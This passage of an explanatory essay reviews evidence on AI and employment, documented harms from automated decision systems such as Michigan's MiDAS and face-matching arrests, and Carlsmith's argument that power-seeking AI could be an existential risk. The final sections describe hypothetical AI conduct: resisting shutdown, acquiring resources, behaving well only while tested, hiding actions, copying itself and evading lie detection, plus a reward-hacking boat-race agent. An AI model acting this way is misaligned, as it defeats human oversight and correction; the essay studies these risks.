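The first version of *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported average time savings of only 3 per cent. If customers received the full benefit of such a saving and e were 0.5, the formula above would predict a fall in employment of about 1.5 per cent. The near-zero results are therefore good evidence against a large effect by 2024, but weak evidence about what happens once AI saves much more time.

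Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms for another year and got a different result. They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, and measured how far employment later departed from that trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was 11 per cent further below trend than at comparable firms that had not.

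The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Larger firms moved staff out of exposed occupations without shrinking overall. Across all adopters, employment in exposed occupations was about 25 per cent below its earlier trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations.

The extra year explains only part of the difference between the two Danish studies, because the gap at the firms in the central bank's study had begun to open in 2023. The studies also define adoption differently, and Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm that already planned to run with fewer people may have bought AI for that reason. The trend is based on 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. If adopters had grown unusually fast in those years, they would later have fallen below the trend even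 without AI.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also understate AI's effect on employment. A copywriting agency may lose its clients to ChatGPT without using AI itself, and a manager may stop recruiting because they expect better software soon. Both would reduce employment at firms that count as non-adopters.

Central banks elsewhere have reported similar patterns. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a Reserve Bank of Australia staff note, found little evidence of material disruption and only tentative signs of weakness, mainly among younger workers in exposed jobs. Major also points out that exposure measures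 what AI could do, not whether employers are using it.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a much larger number. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

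The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between projected and actual jobs, not a count of people whom AI put out of work. The researchers extended the earlier trend to 2026, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number was about 31.9 million. The number of white-collar jobs has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023. The rest of the gap is growth that did not happen, and the researchers say the missing workers were never hired.

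The result depends heavily on the trend. If factors unrelated to AI slowed annual white-collar employment growth by about two thirds of a percentage point after 2019, they would explain the entire gap. Such factors include higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring, both of which the researchers mention. The supply of workers has also weakened, with the American labour force shrinking by a million in the year to November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

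A shortage of workers cannot fully explain the fall in white-collar employment, though, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The report also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. This fits the payroll evidence on young workers, but the report does not separate AI's effect on the gap from the effects of the other causes.

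### Forecasts and the unemployment rate

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to have only modest economic effects over a decade. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI learns from workers and can then replace them. With settings chosen to match US data, the model implies that productivity triples and employment falls by 23 per cent, with half of the job losses within five years. These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions rather than observed in the economy.

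US unemployment has fallen so far, from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment can fall because people give up looking for work, and the labour force did shrink that month. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell, by 547,000, and it would have risen if many people had given up looking. Construction and manufacturing added a few thousand jobs each, and Rainey attributes the growth in manufacturing partly to investment in AI.

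Other reviews of the evidence are cautious. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says the evidence is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim AI has harmed particular groups of workers. This caution seems right about the size of AI's effect, but too dismissive of the fall in hiring of young people, which researchers have now found in several countries.

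The five-year period in Amodei's forecast ends in 2030, so it is too early to say the forecast has failed. Unemployment on the scale he predicted would be a different problem from anything measured so far, partly because people might lose political power if nobody needed their labour.

### What losing a job does to people

Total employment can stay the same while some people lose a great deal. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with the same employer and lost their jobs in the early 1980s, when their firms were cutting staff heavily. The skills they had used in their old jobs were often worth little to a new employer, and more than five years later they were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept those jobs.

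Losing a job does more damage when many people are looking for work at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs gave up the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their careers if unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 per cent. AI would therefore probably harm each displaced worker less if it spread slowly than if it spread suddenly, even if the same number of jobs disappeared.

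Layoffs can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked employment records from Pennsylvania to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. They focused on mass layoffs because in smaller ones employers might have picked out workers who were already ill. Many of these men lost factory jobs in a deep recession, so the figures may not apply to an accountant who loses work to a chatbot today.

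Most of the young people in the recent studies failed to get a job rather than lost one. The closest evidence on them comes from people who left university during a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that such graduates in Canada earned about 9 per cent less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten, largely because they moved to better employers as the economy recovered. Employers start hiring beginners again when a recession ends, but if AI permanently does the work on which junior programmers used to learn, a recovery will not bring those first jobs back.

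## What happens when a limited system is trusted to judge people?

Tax offices, hospitals and police forces use software to help decide whom to investigate, treat or arrest. Some of these programs are narrow AI, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Their worst failures have a lot in common. An organization uses a program in conditions that don't suit it, or has it predict a proxy for what matters, and staff accept the output because it comes from a computer. The program then repeats the same mistake in every case of the same kind, whereas the mistakes of individual caseworkers would vary.

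A program can look accurate and still fail in use. Epic, an American software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicts sepsis very well in old records, but on a ward the prescription comes too late for the prediction to be useful.

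Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes doctors less likely to overrule such a tool. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they thought was an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

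### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out later what they were entitled to. For the poorest families it pays up to 96 per cent, so a family that loses its entitlement can owe tens of thousands of euros. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors.

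The system used machine learning. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), its developers compared correct and incorrect past applications, and the model scored new ones on several dozen risk factors. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one could raise the score. The government later argued that this did not amount to using nationality. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster but was not told why the score was high. The authority suspended the family's payments during this review.

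The model estimated the risk that a form was inaccurate, which is a poor proxy for fraud. A missing signature could lead the authority to reclaim everything a family had received. A much simpler rule made things worse. If people labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority recorded intent or gross negligence without checking, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Officials also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason not to search thoroughly for innocent explanations.

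Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and "small" seems right. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a Politico report, describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children who received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012, before the authority had adopted the model. The ordeal lasted nine years and drove her into depression and burnout. Officials also searched for suspects by nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Harsh rules and the people who enforced them caused most of the harm, and the model helped determine which families suffered it.

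### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS followed fixed rules, some of them bad, rather than learning from data.

One MiDAS rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone might earn $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other nine. The rule would count this as $200 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person would appear to have hidden income while claiming. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded fraud and added a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

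MiDAS, Michigan's computer system for detecting unemployment fraud, produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial review found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that this figure applies only to findings that no human had reviewed. The state later admitted that it had not had a human double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

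A fuller review by the state in 2017 found errors in 85 per cent of 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and in 44 per cent of 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. But even with staff involved, a 44 per cent error rate in accusing people is indefensible.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people were falsely accused. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and others were still failing credit checks years later.

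### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) found an error in one widely used algorithm that had not obviously malfunctioned. They examined the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital, and estimated that the industry applied algorithms of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

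The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more because they need expensive care. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, although its developers had deliberately left race out of the data.

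Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 47 per cent of those who qualified instead of 18 per cent.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the bias. The mistake was choosing cost as the target. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

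### Wrongful arrests after face matching

Police use face-matching software to search for an unknown person in a database of photographs, such as mugshots and driving licences. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how close the suspect's numbers are to those of every face in the database, and lists the most similar faces. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over one wrongful arrest, warns that a similarity score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person.

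The chance depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose that police search one million faces, that the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that the right person is in the database and the software finds them. Then, on average:

false matches = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

share of matches that are right = 0.8 / (0.8 + 10) ≈ 7%

A given match is wrong about 93 per cent of the time, even with an error rate of one in 100,000. The Florida system in the lawsuit held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the same error rate, searching that many faces would produce 385 false matches, and about one match in 500 would be right.

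This calculation treats all matches alike. When the photograph is clear, the right person will usually be near the top of the list, so the first name deserves more trust than the tenth. That advantage shrinks when the photograph is grainy, and if the culprit is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong.

Independent evidence can make matches much more reliable. Suppose the culprit must live near the scene, and only one in 50 of the innocent people in the database does. Checking addresses would cut the average number of false matches from ten to 0.2. With an average of 0.8 true matches, 80 per cent of the remaining matches would be correct (0.8 / 1.0).

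A photo line-up is much weaker evidence than an address. The software picks someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick the same person for the same reason. According to the complaint, a witness picked the software's wrong match from a line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States.

Robert Dillon, the plaintiff, was one of the 15. In 2024 police in Jacksonville Beach matched him to a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and staff had described the suspect as a regular customer. Number-plate readers had not recorded his vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. According to the complaint, which gives only Dillon's side, the officer knew this and left it out of his warrant application.

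Kimberlee Williams's case shows how one error can spread. The ACLU of Maryland says that three counties in the state charged her with bank fraud because of the same false match. After one county dropped its charges, the ACLU says, she spent another two months in jail fighting the others.

A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest somebody based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling allows Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was not at the bank when the suspect presented a fraudulent cheque there, to continue his lawsuit against a detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The local police department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads, according to the complaint, as did the policy in Jacksonville Beach. Such policies do not stop automation bias if nobody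 has to show what else they checked.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones in one-to-one comparisons. The best algorithms had much smaller differences.

### A death in Arizona

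On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator at the wheel was supposed to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent needless stops, and had disabled Volvo's own automatic brakes.

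Domingos had warned of a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag. In Tempe, the car's failure to recognize Herzberg was only part of the problem. People had written rules that made it discard its record of her path and delay braking. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that usually works.

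### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

These totals don't measure how often AI fails. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of decisions the systems made, and nobody has one. The totals also ignore how many people each incident harmed, so Michigan's 40,000 false accusations count the same as a single wrongful arrest. And they rise when journalists become more interested in AI or more companies use it, even if the systems are getting safer.

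One entry suggests how much the databases could miss. Miami's police made 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 per cent of the defendants learned that the police had used the technology, so most had no chance to challenge a match. The number of innocent defendants is unknown. The 15 known wrongful arrests are therefore a minimum, although they come from a very large number of searches, with more than 8,000 a month in the Florida system alone.

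### Do people judge any better?

The obvious defence of these systems is that people make terrible mistakes without them. According to the Innocence Project, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69 per cent of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. Tired, prejudiced or inconsistent officials also harm people, usually without leaving a record that researchers could analyse.

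There is good evidence that mechanical rules often predict better than experts do. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two in predicting things like diagnoses and school performance. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court if released on bail. In their simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 25 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by comparing strict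 and lenient judges. The potential gain is large, though its exact size is uncertain because of this missing data.

COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that it was right about 65 per cent of the time. Groups of people recruited online, who read only a short description of each defendant, did about as well, and so did a formula that used just age and previous convictions.

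The deeper objection is that nobody can predict most individuals' futures well. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about families whom sociologists had followed since a child's birth, and asked the teams to predict outcomes when the child was 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best machine-learning models predicted these outcomes poorly, and only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

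In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. Most used decades-old statistical methods. The researchers argue that even accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, if a program predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, reminding the defendant by text message may be a better response than jail.

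An algorithm can beat a judge and still be wrong about a third of the people it assesses. The bail study supports using algorithms where their makers can measure the right outcome and test them against the current decision-makers. It does not justify MiDAS, which nobody had shown to be better than the staff it replaced, or the cost algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong outcome.

### Who found the errors, and how long correction took

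| Case | Harm began | Who exposed the error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Before 2013 | Parents, lawyers, the ombudsman and journalists | Still paying compensation in 2026 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | Claimants' lawyers and the state auditor | Final approval of a settlement in 2024 |
| Health-care algorithm | By 2013 | Academic researchers in 2019 | New target tested with the manufacturer |
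| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | Williams and the defence | Last charges dismissed in December 2021 |
| Uber crash | March 2018 | Federal investigators | Revised software before road tests resumed that December |

In Michigan, the lawyers who challenged the accusations found that the state could offer no evidence for them. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings survived only 8 per cent of appeals. The state stopped the automatic decisions in 2015 but fought the claim for damages until its Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. The $20 million settlement went to about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each, and Michigan Public (2022) notes that not everyone wrongly accused was eligible.

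The Dutch correction has been even slower. The ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. To meet that deadline, the foundation handling most claims must settle at least 675 a month, but it was settling about 300 in September 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have since asked the government about a November ruling that holds the state liable for harm to one victim's children (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

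Officials made new errors while correcting the old ones. The newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, which delayed help for actual victims. The ministry replied that it could not determine the number without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). It does not plan to reclaim the money.

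A wrong arrest is easier to disprove, but that can still take months. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, although bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and the police chief admitted his department had made errors. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps's lawyers have still not obtained a statement clearing her. The charges against Dillon lasted only weeks, but Good Morning America reports that he needed nearly a year to get the arrest off his record.

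Most of these errors left people time to object, unlike a false missile warning or the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market, which unfolded in minutes. But people can object only if they know something has gone wrong. An accused parent gets a bill and a suspect gets arrested, but a patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over didn't even receive a refusal. Researchers found that error because they had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders can rarely obtain. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to get the data and code behind one European city's welfare-fraud scores.

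## What separates these harms from a risk to the whole species?

However badly the harms of narrow AI hurt their victims, they leave other people able to respond, which an existential catastrophe would not. Nothing could undo Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona, but investigators worked out why the self-driving car had hit her, and Uber changed its software before testing on roads again. People can also respond to manipulative feeds, lost jobs and false accusations of fraud.

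### Defining an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a disaster would affect, from one person to nearly all future generations, and severity is how badly it would affect them. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, a fatal car crash is personal but "crushing", and a genocide is crushing for a whole people. An existential disaster would be crushing for almost everyone who might ever live.

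Extinction is only one of the four types of existential risk that Bostrom lists. Humanity might also survive but never reach an advanced level of technology, reach it with terrible flaws that nobody could correct, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its own prospects permanently.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. Neither definition is strictly about the biological species, so neither philosopher would call it a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into something else and lived well. In a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord adds that the definition is not meant to exclude the value of animals or the environment.

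In both definitions, the main harm is the loss of the future. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the last 1 per cent of deaths would matter far more than the first 99, because survivors could rebuild. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives to lose.

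Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction is much less clearly an enormous harm on some theories of ethics, for example because people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything. Someone who holds such a theory may still consider a permanent worldwide dictatorship a catastrophe.

Greaves also shows that "permanent" cannot mean that recovery is impossible. A dictatorship that controlled the whole world and had a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity died out would still seem to be an existential catastrophe, despite the 1 per cent chance that it would end sooner. Recoverability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how likely recovery is.

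### Could AI become far more capable than people?

The argument that a superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe starts with its capability. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved version of itself, and that version could build an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

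Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives some physical reasons to think that human intelligence is far below the limit. A brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles a second. Speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, but one as intelligent as a person and thousands of times faster would be formidable.

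The main objection is that improvements may get harder to find. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that Good's explosion remains a theory without empirical confirmation. AI systems now help to build their successors, but this alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose that the first improvement adds 10 points of capability and that each later one is r times as large as the one before:

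total gain = 10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is 0.5, the total never exceeds 20 points, and if r is 0.9, it never exceeds 100. If r is 1 or more, growth continues until something else runs out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments. Nobody knows what r would be, or whether it would stay the same.

Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It requires only that AI outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. That could happen gradually, and many competing systems could reach that level at about the same time.

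### Would its goals differ from ours?

A very capable machine is dangerous only if it does something people don't want. In Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because it pursues a goal that leaves out nearly everything its makers care about, not because it lacks ability.

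In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith illustrates this with a chess program whose goal is to lose. A cleverer version would be better at losing, but its goal would still be to lose. Likewise, a cleverer version of Facebook's 2018 ranker would have found better ways to get comments.

There is good evidence that AI systems pursue the wrong targets. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, so instead of finishing the race it went round in circles, crashing and catching fire while it collected points. Hadshar puts the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness in the same category. In other experiments Hadshar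 cites, more capable programs strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly.

None of these failures was catastrophic, and there is reason to expect that the worst failures will not reach the public. Developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before release. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would be useless, so even a reckless company would have little reason to sell it. To do enormous damage, a system would need a fault subtle enough to go undetected in testing but serious enough to cause extreme behaviour later.

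Carlsmith thinks this combination is quite possible. Tests cannot cover every situation a system will meet, and a system that understands what its testers are looking for might behave well in order to be released. This reply is reasonable, but in 2023 Hadshar found only a few examples of AI systems whose learned goal matched the intended one in training and diverged from it afterwards. Those examples were harmless and open to other interpretations.

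### Why would it seek power?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. Bostrom later developed the same idea. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and influence over people are also useful for almost any ambitious goal.

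This argument does not apply to narrow AI, mainly because it requires a system that makes plans and can model how power would help it carry them out. AlphaGo plans its moves, but it models only the board, so it cannot plan to stop somebody from unplugging it. Facebook's ranker and the Dutch risk model contain even less information about their situation.

Critics can extend the point to more advanced systems. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require plans about the wider world, and companies might automate most work with specialized tools. Even a system that plans may gain little from seizing power if its task is small or the attempt is likely to fail. Carlsmith accepts that specialized tools may do much of the work, but expects companies to build planning systems too, because many of the most valuable tasks benefit from planning.

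The evidence on this step was thin when Hadshar reviewed it. It consisted of theoretical arguments and some formal proofs, with no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. The review came before companies had deployed many language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it is of little use for judging them.

### Could people correct it?

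People might be able to stop a system that began to seek power, but Carlsmith explains why this could be harder than cleaning up after an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to remove, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable system with a plan might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers or persuade people to protect it.

The usual objection is that weaker systems would fail first, giving people a warning and time to improve their methods. Carlsmith expects such warnings but doubts they would be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Fewer failures might then mean that systems had become either safer or better at avoiding detection. Some companies or governments might also keep using a system they knew to be dangerous, because it was profitable or a rival had one.

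Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still growing. More encouragingly, countries such as the United States built far fewer reactors after several nuclear accidents, and governments have largely prevented human cloning.

Seeking power is also much easier than getting it. A system might need laboratories, workers and chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and these are hard to hide. It would face human opponents with their own AI tools, and perhaps other AI systems with different goals. Carlsmith considers it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures. The step from seeking power to getting it is probably the weakest in the argument, because it depends on a contest between future systems and future defences, and nobody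 can observe either.

### How likely is the whole chain?

Carlsmith gave each condition in his argument a rough probability, assuming the earlier conditions hold. A poster from Imperial College London uses the same approach to explain how a series of separate judgements combines into an overall estimate.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
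| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 5 per cent. The result is sensitive to each judgement. Doubling only the third figure, to 80 per cent, would double the result to 10 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

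Carlsmith describes the figures as unstable and subjective. Long chains can make a conclusion look too unlikely, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and a catastrophe could happen even if some of the conditions are false. But detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and Carlsmith admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. The number is best treated as a summary of his judgement. The chain is more useful, because critics can see exactly which steps to dispute.

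### Six criteria

Under Bostrom's definition, a risk to the species has to be both enormous in scope and crushing in severity. One of his examples is global warming of a hundredth of a degree, which would affect everybody but go unnoticed. A wrongful arrest can ruin a life but affects few people.

Humanity can recover from even the worst disasters in history, but not from an existential one. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classes even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity as a whole, because the survivors could eventually recover. He adds that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, and that it may be final for the people it kills.

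Another difference is whether society can learn by trial and error. People made cars, medicines and factories safer largely by studying accidents. Bostrom and Ord both argue that this method cannot work for an existential catastrophe, because nobody gets a second attempt. Even a recoverable harm can continue for a long time if nobody notices the failure. Hospitals used the health-care algorithm for years before anyone found its error.

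Another difference, in Carlsmith's argument, is whether the source of the harm resists correction. A system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist losing that power. People therefore have a much better chance of stopping it before the damage becomes existential.

The last criterion is how much of the claim rests on evidence rather than inference. This affects how confident anyone should be that a disaster could happen, not how bad it would be. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers, for example, assumed that the danger would begin when machines became conscious, without showing that machines could become conscious.

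Bareis and colleagues note that such futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. But waiting for direct evidence would mean ignoring every existential risk, since nobody would be left to examine the evidence after an extinction. Bostrom compares the situation to a dark cave that may contain a hungry lion. Not knowing whether the lion is there is a good reason to stay outside.

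The cave analogy works only if there is some reason to suspect a lion. For AI, evidence of systems pursuing the wrong targets provides one. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on consciousness, but its later steps still rely heavily on inference. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who all worked on existential risk, and several said practical examples played only a small part in their concern.

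### Applying the criteria

The table applies these criteria to the present harms at roughly their current scale, and to a superintelligence that seeks power against human wishes.

| | Who is affected | Worst effects | Recovery | Trial and error | Resistance to correction | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political influence | Possibly whole electorates | Usually small shifts in opinion; violence in extreme cases | Likely for societies, impossible for the dead | Possible if outsiders can study the ranking | Owners and politicians who benefit | Experiments on opinions; inference about elections and violence |
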